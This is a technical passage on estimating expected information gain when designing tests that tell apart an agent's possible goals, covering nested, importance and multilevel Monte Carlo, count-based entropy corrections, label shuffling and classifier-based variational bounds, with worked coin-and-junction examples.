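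Each outcome is still compared with N − 1 independent draws from the prior, so the bias is the same as with that many fresh goals. Leaving out the goal that generated the outcome is essential, because including it makes the bias negative (contrastive bounds use this). The engineering models in the study take a lot of compute to run, but once the model has run for a set of parameters, comparing its output with any outcome takes almost none. The saving is somewhat smaller for agents, because the tester must still pass each of the N runs through every other surrogate to read its action probabilities, about a million readings in the example.

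### Drawing goals that fit the outcome

Most goals drawn from the prior poorly match any particular outcome, which makes V large. Importance sampling draws the inner goals from another distribution, q, that favours goals likely to have produced the outcome. To correct for the change, it multiplies each probability by the goal's prior density divided by its density under q. The inner average remains unbiased for p(y) as long as q can produce every goal under which the outcome is possible. If q were the posterior, every weighted term would equal p(y) and a single draw would be enough.

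The tester doesn't know the posterior but can approximate it. Beck and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution fitted to the posterior's peak. For each outcome, an optimiser searches for the goal with the highest posterior density. The curvature of the log posterior at that point sets the width of the normal distribution, so a sharper peak gives a narrower distribution.

In a test on a nonlinear model with one unknown parameter, the method needed five inner draws per outcome to reach an error of 0.001 nats, while the plain estimator needed 100,000. Finding the peak took about 30 more model runs per outcome, but the total was still thousands of times smaller. At an error of 0.01 nats, the method ran about a hundred times faster than the plain estimator.

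Importance sampling reduces the constants in the error but doesn't change the rate at which it shrinks. For very small errors, ten times the accuracy still takes 1,000 times as much computation. Beck and colleagues saw computation grow only about a hundredfold for each tenfold gain in accuracy over the range they timed, because five or fewer inner draws were enough there. One can also drop the inner draws and use the formula for the fitted normal distribution directly. This takes less computation, but it leaves an error that more samples can't remove unless the posterior is normal.

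The approximation requires the log posterior to be twice differentiable in θ. This can hold even when actions are discrete. In the junction example, the agent can only turn one way or the other, but the probability of each turn changes smoothly with θ. The approximation can fail for a planner that always takes the best available action. Suppose the planner goes for the coin whenever its weight on the coin exceeds 0.6, and ignores the coin otherwise. After seeing it go for the coin, the tester's posterior is flat between 0.6 and 1 and zero elsewhere. The flat region has no peak and zero curvature, which would make the fitted distribution infinitely wide. The approximation also doesn't apply to a long list of unrelated goals, such as "collect keys" or "avoid doors", because derivatives aren't defined over such a list.

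Even when the posterior is smooth, a normal approximation can work badly at the edge of the goal space. If the agent turns towards the coin at all ten junctions, the posterior is highest at θ = 1, and a normal distribution centred there puts half its draws above 1, where no goal exists. All ten turns go the same way in 2 of every 11 runs. Describing the goal by its log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), moves the peak away from the edge and solves this problem. Huan and colleagues also warn that the normal approximation can be unstable when the posterior has heavy tails, and suggest using a heavier-tailed distribution instead.

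Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the search for the peak is necessary. The tester already knows the goal that generated each simulated outcome and could centre q there instead, though this still requires the curvature. Beck and colleagues tried this and found it inefficient because the generating goal can be too far from the peak. Huan and colleagues cite later work by Englezou, Waite and Woods in which the loss of accuracy could be modest.

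Huan and colleagues also describe a scheme by Feng and Marzouk that needs no derivatives, so it better suits a planner with abrupt switches. It builds q for each outcome from the goals and probabilities already calculated for earlier outcomes. One can also train a network to propose goals from the outcome, an idea that belongs with the variational bounds.

### Correcting a cheap estimate in stages

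Multilevel Monte Carlo improves the rate itself. It starts with an estimate that uses very few inner goals per outcome, which takes little compute but is badly biased. It then estimates how much that value would change each time the number of inner goals is doubled. Adding these corrections to the first estimate gives the value for the largest M, with its small bias.

The method is efficient because the corrections have little noise. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2019) calculates each correction from one outcome and one set of inner goals, split in half. The correction is the average of the two halves' log probabilities minus the log probability from the full set. If the halves give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the full set gives 0.5 and the correction is −0.03 bits. The correction can never be positive, which is consistent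 with the upward bias of estimates that use fewer inner goals.

The two halves typically differ by an amount of order 1/√M. The correction depends on the square of that difference, so it is of order 1/M and its variance is of order 1/M². Each doubling of M cuts the variance to a quarter and doubles the computation per outcome. The best allocation uses about a third as many outcomes at each stage as at the one before, so the total computation falls by about 30% per stage and most of it goes into the early stages. Reaching an error of ε then takes computation of order 1/ε², as for an ordinary average, compared with 1/ε³ for nested Monte Carlo.

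Goda and colleagues compared multilevel sampling with the plain estimator at an error of 0.0005 nats. The plain estimator needed over 380 times as much computation on a simple linear model, over 50 times as much when each experiment consisted of ten repeated measurements, and about 30 times as much for each of three blood-sampling schedules in a model of drug concentration. Both methods used Laplace importance sampling throughout, so these reductions in computation are in addition to those from better inner draws. In theory, however, the advantage is inversely proportional to the target error, so for a tester who needs an error of only 0.005 nats, the thirtyfold reduction might shrink to about threefold. For a rough first ranking, the plain estimator may be just as good.

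Multilevel sampling does not require derivatives with respect to the goal, but the proof requires that the ratio p(y | θ)/p(y) and its logarithm rarely take extreme values when θ and y are drawn independently. Formally, certain averages of their powers must be finite. This condition holds in the junction example, but it fails if some goals rule out an outcome that others allow, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The planner that switches at 0.6 violates it for this reason. Giving every surrogate a small chance of a random action restores the condition, but the tester is then scoring slightly different surrogates. If the chance is very small, the corrections will still be erratic at practical values of M.

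The staged estimate keeps the bias of its last stage. A randomised version, on which *Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020) builds, removes that bias. For each outcome, the program picks a stage at random, calculates only that stage's correction and divides it by the probability of picking the stage. On average, this gives the sum of the whole infinite series of corrections. The probabilities must fall fast enough from stage to stage to keep the expected computing time finite, but slowly enough to keep the variance finite. Under the rates above, multiplying the probability by a fixed factor at each stage meets the first condition if the factor is below a half and the second if it is above a quarter. A rare late stage can still take a long time and have a large effect on the estimate.

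The accuracy of the simulator can also vary between stages. Beck, Dia and colleagues (2018), in *Multilevel Double Loop Monte Carlo and Stochastic Collocation Methods with Importance Sampling*, increase the number of inner draws and refine the simulator's numerical grid together, so that few runs use the finest grid. A tester could try the same with a planner that looks further ahead at each stage, provided its action probabilities converge as the search deepens.

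### Replacing random draws with evenly spread points

All these methods draw samples at random, which leaves gaps and clusters. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the points evenly, so the error falls faster for smooth functions. *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (Bartuska, Liu and Tempone, 2026) reviews versions for EIG that reach an error of ε with computation almost of order ε^(−10/9), or ε^(−8/9) when combined with multilevel sampling. At those rates, ten times the accuracy takes only about 13 or 8 times as much computation.

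EIG is difficult for these methods even in the engineering problems they were designed for, because the logarithm tends to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero. Bartuska and colleagues address this with importance sampling, which leaves the value of the integral unchanged. Their new estimator takes the median of several randomised estimates, and its error can fall faster than any inverse power of the number of points when the functions are smooth enough. For EIG, they can guarantee this rate only for the inner average.

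Agents add a difficulty in the outer average. A simulator typically picks an action by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and checking which action's interval contains it. A tiny change in that number can switch the action and alter the rest of the run, so the outcome jumps as the random numbers vary, and the conditions for the fast rates do not hold. The inner average, over goals for a fixed run, has no such jumps if the action probabilities change smoothly with the weights. For agents, the method is therefore more promising when used to spread the goals evenly, with ordinary random rollouts.

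## Counting outcomes when policies can only be sampled

Every estimator so far uses the probabilities that a surrogate policy assigns to its actions, but some surrogates do not provide them. A language model behind a commercial interface may return only text, and a planner may choose actions through a randomised search without computing their probabilities. The same difficulty arises when action probabilities are available but the tester records only where the run ended, because the environment's terms then no longer cancel. In all these cases, the tester can still run each surrogate R times and count the outcomes.

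### The plug-in estimate

Let p̂ₖ(c) be the fraction of goal k's R rollouts that had outcome c, and let p̂(c) be the average of these fractions over the goals, using the prior weights. The plug-in estimate treats the fractions as if they were the true probabilities:

estimated EIG = H(p̂) − Σₖ wₖ H(p̂ₖ)

Suppose that in test A, where the coin is away from the right-hand end, the coin-seeking surrogate ends at the coin in 17 of 20 rollouts and the other surrogate in 5 of 20. The fractions are 0.85 and 0.25, and their average is 0.55. The estimate is 0.993 − 0.711 = 0.28 bits, which happens to be almost exactly the true value.

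When the agent is a language model, the tester must first sort its free-text answers into a short list of outcomes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) draws 60 answers per scenario and assigns each to one of four categories: the first action, the second action, a refusal, or an invalid answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) also keeps a category for answers that its parser cannot read. A tester should keep categories for refusals and unreadable answers too, since agents with different goals may refuse at different rates.

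### Why counting finds information that is not there

In test B, the open arena, both surrogates are equally likely to finish in any of 50 cells, so the true expected information gain is 0 bits. With one rollout each, they finish in different cells with probability 0.98. When they do, the observed fractions match those of two goals that never lead to the same cell, and the estimate is 1 bit. The expected estimate is therefore 0.98 bits.

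With n independent rollouts and C possible outcomes, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (C − 1)/(2n) nats on average, so more rollouts shrink the error. To derive this, consider an outcome of probability p. The fraction of rollouts with that outcome has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The outcome contributes −p ln p to the entropy, and the second derivative of this term is −1/p. The average error in the contribution is about half the product of these two quantities, or −(1 − p)/(2n). Summing over all C outcomes gives −(C − 1)/(2n).

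The EIG is a difference of two entropies with different errors. Each goal's own entropy comes from R runs and is too low by (C − 1)/(2R). If the K goals have equal weights and the same outcome distribution, the entropy of the average comes from KR runs and is too low by only (C − 1)/(2KR). Subtracting gives

bias ≈ (C − 1)(K − 1) / (2KR) nats

For test B this is 49/(4R) nats. The table compares it with the exact average of the plug-in estimate, found by summing over the binomial distribution of the number of runs in each cell.

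| Rollouts per goal | Formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 20 | 0.88 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 50 | 0.35 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 200 | 0.09 bits | 0.10 bits |

The formula is a first-order approximation, and at R = 10 it gives a value above 1 bit, the most information that any test of two goals can provide. It becomes reliable once most cells contain several runs.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the same expression for a sample of n pairs, where n = KR here. In one of Bâ's examples, with three age groups of drivers and four levels of insurance claim, the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats and the bias from 100 records is 0.03, about three times as large. Bâ also uses Wilks's theorem, which implies that if goal and outcome are unrelated, 2n times the estimate in nats approximately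 follows a chi-squared distribution with (C − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. For test B, that makes the bias five times the standard deviation. At R = 200, repeated estimates would cluster within about 0.02 bits of each other, around a value 0.1 bits too high.

If the goals lead to different outcome distributions, the same derivation gives

bias ≈ (1/2R) × [ Σₖ wₖ(Cₖ − 1) − Σ_c Σₖ wₖ² pₖ(c)(1 − pₖ(c)) / p(c) ] nats

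where Cₖ is the number of outcomes that goal k can produce. For test A at R = 20, this is 0.025 bits, so its estimate averages about 0.30 bits and test B's spurious 0.68 would rank above it. If no two goals ever share an outcome, the bias is zero, and the plug-in estimate equals the prior entropy from the first rollout on.

Counting adds most to the estimates for tests with many possible outcomes, even if those outcomes are unrelated to the goal. Nested Monte Carlo has nearly the opposite weakness, since its bias is zero for test B and tends to grow with the information in a test.

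The formula also shows when raw plug-in values can be compared safely. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) estimates the entropy of a reasoning model's final answer from 16 continuations at each point in its reasoning. It acknowledges the bias but treats the estimates as good enough for comparing trends. With 16 runs, the estimate is too low by about 0.05 bits if two answers are possible and by about 0.41 bits if ten are. If the reasoning gradually rules answers out, the earliest estimates are the most understated, and the fall in entropy looks smaller than it is.

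The runs must also be independent. Recording the agent's position at each of 100 steps in a run does not give 100 independent samples. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral, 2024) gives the extra bias for a sequence in which each item depends on the one before. If an agent is either near the coin or away from it, and has a 0.9 probability of staying there at each step, the bias of the entropy estimate is nine times what the usual formula gives for the same number of samples.

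### Correcting the counts

No correction can remove the bias for every distribution, because no unbiased estimator of entropy exists, according to a proof cited by De Gregorio and colleagues. The expected value of any estimate computed from n independent runs is a polynomial in the outcome probabilities, but entropy is not a polynomial because it contains a logarithm. The available corrections reduce the bias under assumptions about outcomes the tester has not seen.

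We can compare them on one sample from test B, where the true EIG is 0, at R = 20. Each surrogate finishes once in 14 cells and twice in three others, and the two surrogates have six cells in common. In the pooled 40 runs, 18 cells have one run, eight have two and two have three. These counts are close to average.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.66 bits |
| Miller–Madow, each entropy corrected separately | 0.57 bits |
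| Miller–Madow, bias formula with the 28 occupied cells | 0.18 bits |
| Miller–Madow, bias formula with all 50 cells | −0.22 bits |
| Grassberger | 0.28 bits |
| Chao–Shen | −0.11 bits |
| Chao–Wang–Jost | −0.04 bits |
| Plug-in minus shuffled value | −0.03 bits |

The Miller–Madow correction adds the first-order term (C − 1)/(2n) to the entropy estimate. The three rows differ because C can mean the number of possible outcomes or the number observed. De Gregorio and colleagues use the number observed, which is often the only count a tester has. Each surrogate covers only 17 of the 50 cells, so the correction to its entropy is far too small. Using all 50 cells makes the correction too large, because the formula overstates the bias at R = 20.

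Grassberger's correction replaces the logarithm of each count with a number chosen to be nearly right on average when every outcome is rare. For a cell with a single run, this number is −1.27 instead of the plug-in formula's ln 1 = 0, which raises the entropy estimate.

The Chao–Shen estimator accounts for the probability of cells that no run has reached. The share of runs that are alone in their cell is a good guide to this probability, which is the chance that the next run will land in a new cell. For one surrogate that share is 14 in 20, so the estimator scales the observed fractions down to 30% of their size. It then divides each cell's contribution by the chance that the cell would appear in the sample, which gives rare observed cells extra weight to account for the unseen ones. The Chao–Wang–Jost estimator applies the same idea using the numbers of outcomes seen exactly once and exactly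 twice.

Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost have the best record in tests where the true value is known. In *To BEE or Not to BEE*, La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025) applied 18 estimators to randomly generated distributions and found that these two settled near the true value with the fewest samples, for both entropy and mutual information. The choice of estimator can make a large difference. In the paper's opening example, the plug-in estimate of the information that a short program leaks was 0.004 nats, while Chao–Shen gave 0.127 nats from the same 500 samples.

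### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimator starts from a prior over possible outcome distributions and computes the average entropy given the counts. The simplest prior has the effect of adding the same number of imaginary runs to every cell. The sample from test B gives an EIG of 0.06 bits with one imaginary run per cell and 0.70 bits with a hundredth of a run. The first prior looks better only because test B is worthless. Even if the two surrogates had shared no cells, the estimate under that prior would have been just 0.11 bits.

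Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, explain that a fixed Dirichlet prior may look vague about the probabilities but is quite specific about the entropy, and a small sample contains too little data to override it. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek (NSB) estimator instead mixes many Dirichlet priors so that all values of the entropy are about equally likely beforehand. NSB requires a known number of possible outcomes, and Archer and colleagues extend the approach to cases where that number is unknown or infinite.

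*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) used NSB to repeat a published study of how strongly a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives that describe it. For Italian, the plug-in estimate was 20% of the maximum possible mutual information, and the NSB estimate was 11%. For Arabic, which had the smallest sample, the estimate fell from 45% to 35%. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, so the original finding largely held, but the plug-in estimate had overstated the strength of the association.

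Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, point out that subtracting two Bayesian entropies is also a problem because the priors selected for the two entropies can be incompatible, which can even make the estimated information negative. They instead estimate the information directly, for cases where one variable has few values and the other has many, such as a tester with a short list of goals and a long list of outcomes. Their prior describes how far the goal probabilities typically shift from one outcome to another, and the data determine the size of that shift.

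Their analysis also shows that, for two equally likely goals, only cells with more than one run provide evidence about the size of the shift, since a single run always belongs to one goal or the other. In the sample from test B, eight cells have exactly two runs. In four of them, both runs come from the same surrogate, and in the other four, one comes from each, which is about what chance would produce. The whole sample best supports a shift of zero, but the estimator averages over other sizes too, so its information estimate is slightly above zero.

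The method therefore needs some outcomes to occur more than once. Hernández and Samengo put the minimum number of runs at about the square root of the effective number of outcomes, which is seven for 50 cells and nearly ten million for 20 free choices among five actions. No correction will produce a reliable estimate from counts of whole trajectories of the second kind.

### Shuffling the goal labels

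A tester can also measure the spurious information directly by pooling the rollouts, assigning the goal labels to them at random, and recalculating the plug-in estimate. Random labels have no connection with the outcomes, so any information in the new estimate is due to chance. For the sample from test B, the average over all shuffles is 0.69 bits, and subtracting it from the original estimate of 0.66 bits leaves −0.03 bits.

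Shuffling needs no formula and no count of possible outcomes, but it measures the bias for a test that can't distinguish the surrogates, and a good test may have much less. Suppose each surrogate's outcomes fall in 25 cells that the other never reaches. The plug-in estimate is then exactly 1 bit, which is correct, but the shuffled value at R = 20 still averages 0.69 bits, so subtracting it leaves only 0.31. Dividing the result by 1 − 0.69, the largest value the subtraction could leave, restores the right answer for perfect separation and keeps zero for no separation, but the result is not guaranteed to be correct for partial separation.

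Shuffling is safer as a check than as a correction. If the plug-in value is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the rollouts provide no evidence that the test separates the goals.

### When corrections fail without warning

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows what happens when nearly every run falls in its own cell. It studies neural networks that divide their inputs into regions and apply a single linear rule within each. It estimates the mutual information between an input's region and its class, so regions correspond to outcomes and classes to goals. The researchers applied four corrections to 138 combinations of dataset, network and layer, and grouped the results by occupancy, the number of occupied regions divided by the number of samples.

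With occupancy below 0.05, all the corrections were small. Miller–Madow, the largest, subtracted 0.11 bits on average, less than the variation between networks trained from different random starts. With occupancy above 0.3, it subtracted 3.7 bits on average and lowered the mean estimate to −1.15 bits, an impossible value.

Above 0.9, Grassberger, Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost all gave plausible numbers, but these were within 0.07 bits of the entropy of the classes, the highest possible value, and so was the uncorrected estimate. When almost every sample is alone in its region, the table of regions and the table of region–class pairs have nearly the same counts, so the corrections to their entropies nearly cancel in the subtraction. The true values are unknown, so some of these high estimates may be close to right, but they would have been just as high if region and class had been unrelated.

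The spread between repeated estimates gave no hint of trouble. It fell from 0.15 bits at low occupancy to 0.03 at occupancies above 0.3.

Miller–Madow's failure is easy to notice only because there were many classes. If every run has its own cell, the correction approaches (K − 1)/2 nats. With ten equally common classes, it subtracts 6.5 bits from an estimate of 3.3 bits, giving an impossible negative result. With two, it subtracts 0.72 bits from 1 bit, leaving a plausible 0.28 bits regardless of the true value. The result is negative only when there are at least four equally common classes. A tester should therefore report occupancy beside every estimate. In test B at R = 20, occupancy is about 0.7, but the better corrections still work because the cells are equally likely and ten of them have repeat visits.

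### Recording less

The bias depends on the number of possible outcomes, which the tester can reduce by merging some of them when recording results. Merging never raises the true EIG, because anything the tester can infer about the goal from a merged outcome could also be inferred from the original. But it usually lowers the bias, sometimes by far more than the information it discards.

Consider a level with two rooms of 20 cells each, one containing the coin and the other the right-hand end. Each surrogate finishes in its own goal's room with probability 0.8. In either room, the coin-seeker finishes in the upper half with probability 0.6, and the other surrogate does so with probability 0.4. Within each half, all ten cells are equally likely.

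| Recorded outcome | Possible outcomes | True EIG | Average estimate, R = 50 | Average estimate, R = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cell | 40 | 0.297 bits | 0.59 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Room and half | 4 | 0.297 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Room | 2 | 0.278 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.28 bits |

Replacing the final cell with the room and half removes over 90% of the bias and discards no information, since the exact cell is random. Recording only the room discards 0.019 bits of information. This loss is worthwhile at R = 50, where the average estimate is the closest of the three to 0.297. At R = 500, recording the room and half is more accurate.

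The tester has to fix the summary before looking at the counts. Suppose the tester instead uses the sample from test B to put each cell into one of two groups, according to which surrogate finished there more often, and splits the ties evenly. Each surrogate then has 17 of its 20 runs in its own group, and the estimate is 0.39 bits. The formula for two outcomes gives a bias of only 0.02 bits, but it applies only when the groups do not depend on the data. If no sensible grouping is known in advance, the tester can find one with some of the rollouts and estimate the EIG with the rest. Training a classifier to predict the goal from the outcome extends this idea and belongs with the variational bounds.

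### Agents that reason before acting

A language-model agent often writes a long reasoning text before it chooses an action. Even if the tester can read the probability of the action after a given text, that is not the probability of the action in the situation. The latter is an average over all the texts that the agent might have written:

p(action | situation, goal k) = average over texts z of p(action | situation, z, goal k)

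If the tested agent's reasoning is visible, the tester can count the text as part of the trajectory and use exact probabilities, but the score will then reflect habits of wording as well as goals. If the reasoning is hidden, the tester has to use the probability of the actions averaged over possible reasoning texts, and estimate that average by sampling texts from the surrogate.

A single sampled reasoning text gives a poor estimate of how likely a policy is to produce each label. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the probability of a label after one reasoning text tended to be close to 0 or 1, because the text had already determined the label. Averaging over many sampled responses moved some of these extreme values towards the middle.

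The logarithm of such an average is biased too. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) estimate the log-probability of a correct answer from one sampled text or, less often, from 32. They note that the estimate is too low on average, which is useful to them because its expected value is a lower bound on the true log-probability. The direction of the bias in an EIG estimate is not known in advance, because errors in the numerator and denominator have opposite effects.

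The EIG estimate can be too low or too high depending on which reasoning texts the tester uses to score actions. For example, suppose the coin-seeking surrogate makes a single choice between the coin and the right-hand end. Four-fifths of its reasoning texts lead it to choose the coin with probability 0.98, and the rest with probability 0.08, for an overall probability of 0.8. The other surrogate has the same probabilities with the two options swapped. As in test A, the true EIG is 0.278 bits. If the tester scores each action with one fresh text per goal, the estimate averages −0.13 bits, because the action is often very unlikely given a fresh text. If the tester instead reuses the text that produced the action as the sample for that text's goal, the action seems too predictable, and the estimate averages 0.58 bits.

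Engineers meet the same structure when an experiment depends on nuisance parameters, which are quantities they do not care about. *Small-noise approximation for Bayesian optimal experimental design with nuisance uncertainty* (2021) shows that both parts of the ratio then need an inner average, and *Laplace-based strategies for Bayesian optimal experimental design with nuisance uncertainty* (2023) derives the resulting bias. Zhu and Hainy (2026), in *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, estimate every probability in the ratio from inner samples. They prove that the error shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary nested Monte Carlo and that a bias remains for any finite inner sample, but they cannot determine its direction.

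Scoring a test by what it reveals about the goal and the reasoning together would make the numerator exact, but it can pick the wrong test when only the goal matters. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Feng and Marzouk, 2019) gives an example in which one setting divides an instrument's sensitivity between two unknown quantities. An even split is best for learning about both, but a researcher who wants to learn only the first should give it all the sensitivity. Scoring goal and reasoning together would similarly favour situations in which the agent's reasoning varies a lot and the action reveals which line of reasoning it followed.

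With more texts, the bias for a single choice soon becomes manageable. In the example, it is about −0.012 bits with 32 fresh texts per goal. Putting the same averaged probabilities into the plug-in formula instead gives a bias of about +0.012 bits. When the goals are on a short list, the two biases are equal and opposite to first order, so averaging the two estimates removes most of the bias, provided no estimated probability is close to zero.

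In the example, averaging the action probabilities after each text gives a variance of 0.13 per text, compared with 0.16 for counting the actions. The difference is small because most texts almost determine the action. For a single choice among a few actions, a tester who cannot read any probabilities therefore loses little by counting. Over a run with many choices, however, the numerator's errors add up from step to step, and counting whole sequences of actions brings back the problem of too many outcomes.

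## Variational bounds: learning one predictor instead of averaging anew for each outcome

Counting treats every outcome as unrelated, so a run that ends one cell away from a familiar run adds nothing to the tester's knowledge of the familiar one. Nested Monte Carlo is similarly wasteful because it averages over M fresh goals to estimate p(y) for one outcome, then discards the result and starts again for the next, even if the two outcomes are nearly identical.

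A variational method instead fits one function, often a neural network, that takes any outcome and returns the missing probability. The function gives similar values to similar outcomes, so each training example improves the estimates for outcomes like it. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, point out that this changes the computation required from N × M to N + M, with M samples to fit the function and N to average its logarithm. The error then falls as T^(−1/2), like that of an ordinary average, instead of T^(−1/3). But the estimate converges to the EIG only if the learned function is exactly right, and otherwise converges to a bound.

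A learned function reduces the number of probability calculations, but it needs extra rollouts for training, whereas nested Monte Carlo needs only N rollouts in total. The learned function may therefore help little when rollouts are slow and action probabilities are quick to read.

### A classifier gives a lower bound

The EIG is also the average of log₂ [ p(goal | y) / p(goal) ], the log ratio of the posterior to the prior for the goal that produced the outcome. Suppose the tester replaces the true posterior with a learned one, q(goal | y):

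lower bound = average over goals and outcomes of log₂ [ q(goal | y) / p(goal) ]

Subtracting this from the EIG cancels the priors and leaves

EIG − lower bound = average over outcomes of KL( p(goal | y) ‖ q(goal | y) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the EIG. The two are equal only if q matches the true posterior for every outcome that can occur. Barber and Agakov used this bound in 2003 to study noisy communication channels, and Foster and colleagues applied it to choosing experiments.

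When the goals are on a list, q is a classifier that reads a rollout and returns a probability for each goal. The average of −log₂ q for the correct goal is the classifier's log loss, the quantity that most classifiers minimise in training. The bound becomes

EIG ≥ H(goal) − log loss

In test A, the best possible classifier gives the coin goal a probability of 0.8 if the agent ends at the coin and 0.2 if it does not. Its log loss is 0.722 bits, so the bound is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, the exact EIG. A classifier that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 instead has a log loss of 0.786 bits and gives a bound of 0.214 bits. With 0.99 and 0.01, the log loss is 1.34 bits and the bound is −0.34 bits, which is useless because the EIG cannot be negative. All three classifiers pick the same goal after each outcome, but the last two are overconfident.

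The classifier needs only samples, so this bound works for agents whose action probabilities the tester cannot read. The outcome can be a whole trajectory or a transcript, as long as the classifier can take it as input. The tester can also choose the labels. To estimate how well a test separates dangerous goals from harmless ones, the tester trains a classifier with those two labels and subtracts its log loss from the entropy of the label distribution. *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Dong and Huan, 2023) uses the bound for a series of experiments, with adjustable weights for telling rival models apart, estimating the parameters within each model, and predicting some other quantity.

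After the real agent takes the test, the same classifier takes the agent's run as input and outputs updated weights on the goals. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* describes a standard procedure in which the learned posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. Any error in that posterior then affects the choice of later tests.

### Why the rollouts must be held out

The argument for the lower bound assumes that the classifier is fixed before the tester draws the rollouts that score it. Scoring it on its own training rollouts can turn the underestimate into an overestimate, as happens with the plug-in estimate.

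To see this, build a classifier from a table of counts. After outcome c, it gives goal k the probability wₖ p̂ₖ(c) / p̂(c), which is Bayes' rule with observed fractions in place of true probabilities. Its score on the training rollouts is

H(goal) − training log loss = Σₖ wₖ Σ_c p̂ₖ(c) log₂ [ p̂ₖ(c) / p̂(c) ]

The right-hand side is the plug-in estimate. No classifier has a lower log loss on those rollouts than this table, so the table scores at least as well on them as the true posterior. The true posterior's score is exactly the EIG on average, so the plug-in estimate is at least the EIG on average. On fresh rollouts, the table's average score is at most the EIG, as it is for any classifier.

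In the earlier sample from test A, 17 of the coin-seeker's 20 rollouts ended at the coin, compared with 5 of the other surrogate's 20. The table therefore gives the coin goal a probability of 0.77 after a run that ends at the coin and 0.17 after one that does not. It scores 0.282 bits on the training rollouts, slightly above the true value of 0.278, and would average 0.274 on fresh ones, slightly below it.

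The difference is much larger for test B, the worthless open arena. In the earlier sample of 20 rollouts per goal, 22 of the 50 cells contained runs from only one of the surrogates. The table assigns the other goal a probability of zero in those cells, so its log loss on fresh rollouts is infinite. Adding one imaginary run per goal to each cell prevents this. The adjusted classifier still scores 0.31 bits on its training rollouts but averages −0.05 bits on fresh ones. The plug-in estimate for this sample was 0.66 bits.

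A tester with few rollouts can use cross-validation, which splits them into, say, five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. The average of the five scores still has an expected value no higher than the EIG. If the tester tries several classifiers and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score is biased upwards again, and the tester needs another set of rollouts to score the chosen classifier fairly.

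Holding out rollouts ensures that any bias is downward, but the estimate is still noisy. Dong, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Normalizing Flows*, emphasise that an estimate of a lower bound is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Even with the best possible classifier for test A, the estimate will exceed the EIG about half the time.

Hainy, Price and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* how much held-out data can matter when choosing an experiment. They compared four models of how an infectious disease spreads through 50 individuals. The experimenter wanted to know which model was right and could count the infected at up to five times within ten days. For each set of times, the researchers simulated 5,000 epidemics per model and trained a decision tree or a random forest (a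 collection of trees that vote) to identify the model from the counts.

They mostly scored each set of times by the classifier's error rate. To compare the chosen times fairly, they then trained a new forest for each set and measured its error on fresh simulations. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

| How the times were chosen | Three counts | Four counts | Five counts |
|---|---|---|---|
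| Tree scored on its training simulations | 53.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Tree scored on separate simulations | 51.5% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| Evenly spaced | 57.1% | 55.2% | 55.1% |

With four or five counts, optimising the training score was hardly better than spacing the counts evenly. It placed the counts early, none later than day 4.25, while optimising the held-out score placed most of them later. A likely reason is that the number of infected individuals varies more early in the epidemic, before almost everyone has caught the disease, which gives a tree more chance patterns to fit. The differences are modest because counts beyond the second added almost nothing.

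The classifiers also needed far fewer simulations than approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which estimates a posterior by finding the stored simulations that most resemble each new dataset. ABC used 100,000 per model. Scoring the possible times for a single count took under a minute with trees, about four minutes with forests and over 18 minutes with ABC on four processor cores. All three methods chose nearly the same time for the count.

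Hainy and colleagues preferred the error rate to the log loss because trees give rough probabilities, which can still rank the right model first. But a test can give a tester useful information without lowering the error rate. If the prior weight on the coin goal is 0.9, "get the coin" remains the more likely goal whatever happens in test A, so the error rate is 10% with or without the test, even though the EIG is above zero.

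### Learning the outcome distribution gives an upper bound

If the tester can read p(y | goal), only p(y) is missing. Replacing it with a learned distribution q(y) gives

upper bound = average over goals and outcomes of log₂ [ p(y | goal) / q(y) ]

This bound exceeds the EIG by KL( p(y) ‖ q(y) ), so we train q by minimizing the bound. In test A, the agent ends at the coin half the time. If q assigns that outcome a probability of 0.6, the bound is 0.307 bits, while the EIG is 0.278 bits.

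For a trajectory, q only needs to predict the actions, because the environment's terms cancel as before. The tester can train one network on runs from all the surrogates to predict the next action from the history, without the goal as an input. The network needs memory because earlier actions are evidence about the goal. Without memory, it makes the same error as averaging the policies at each junction before multiplying, and the bound can stay above the EIG however long the tester trains the network.

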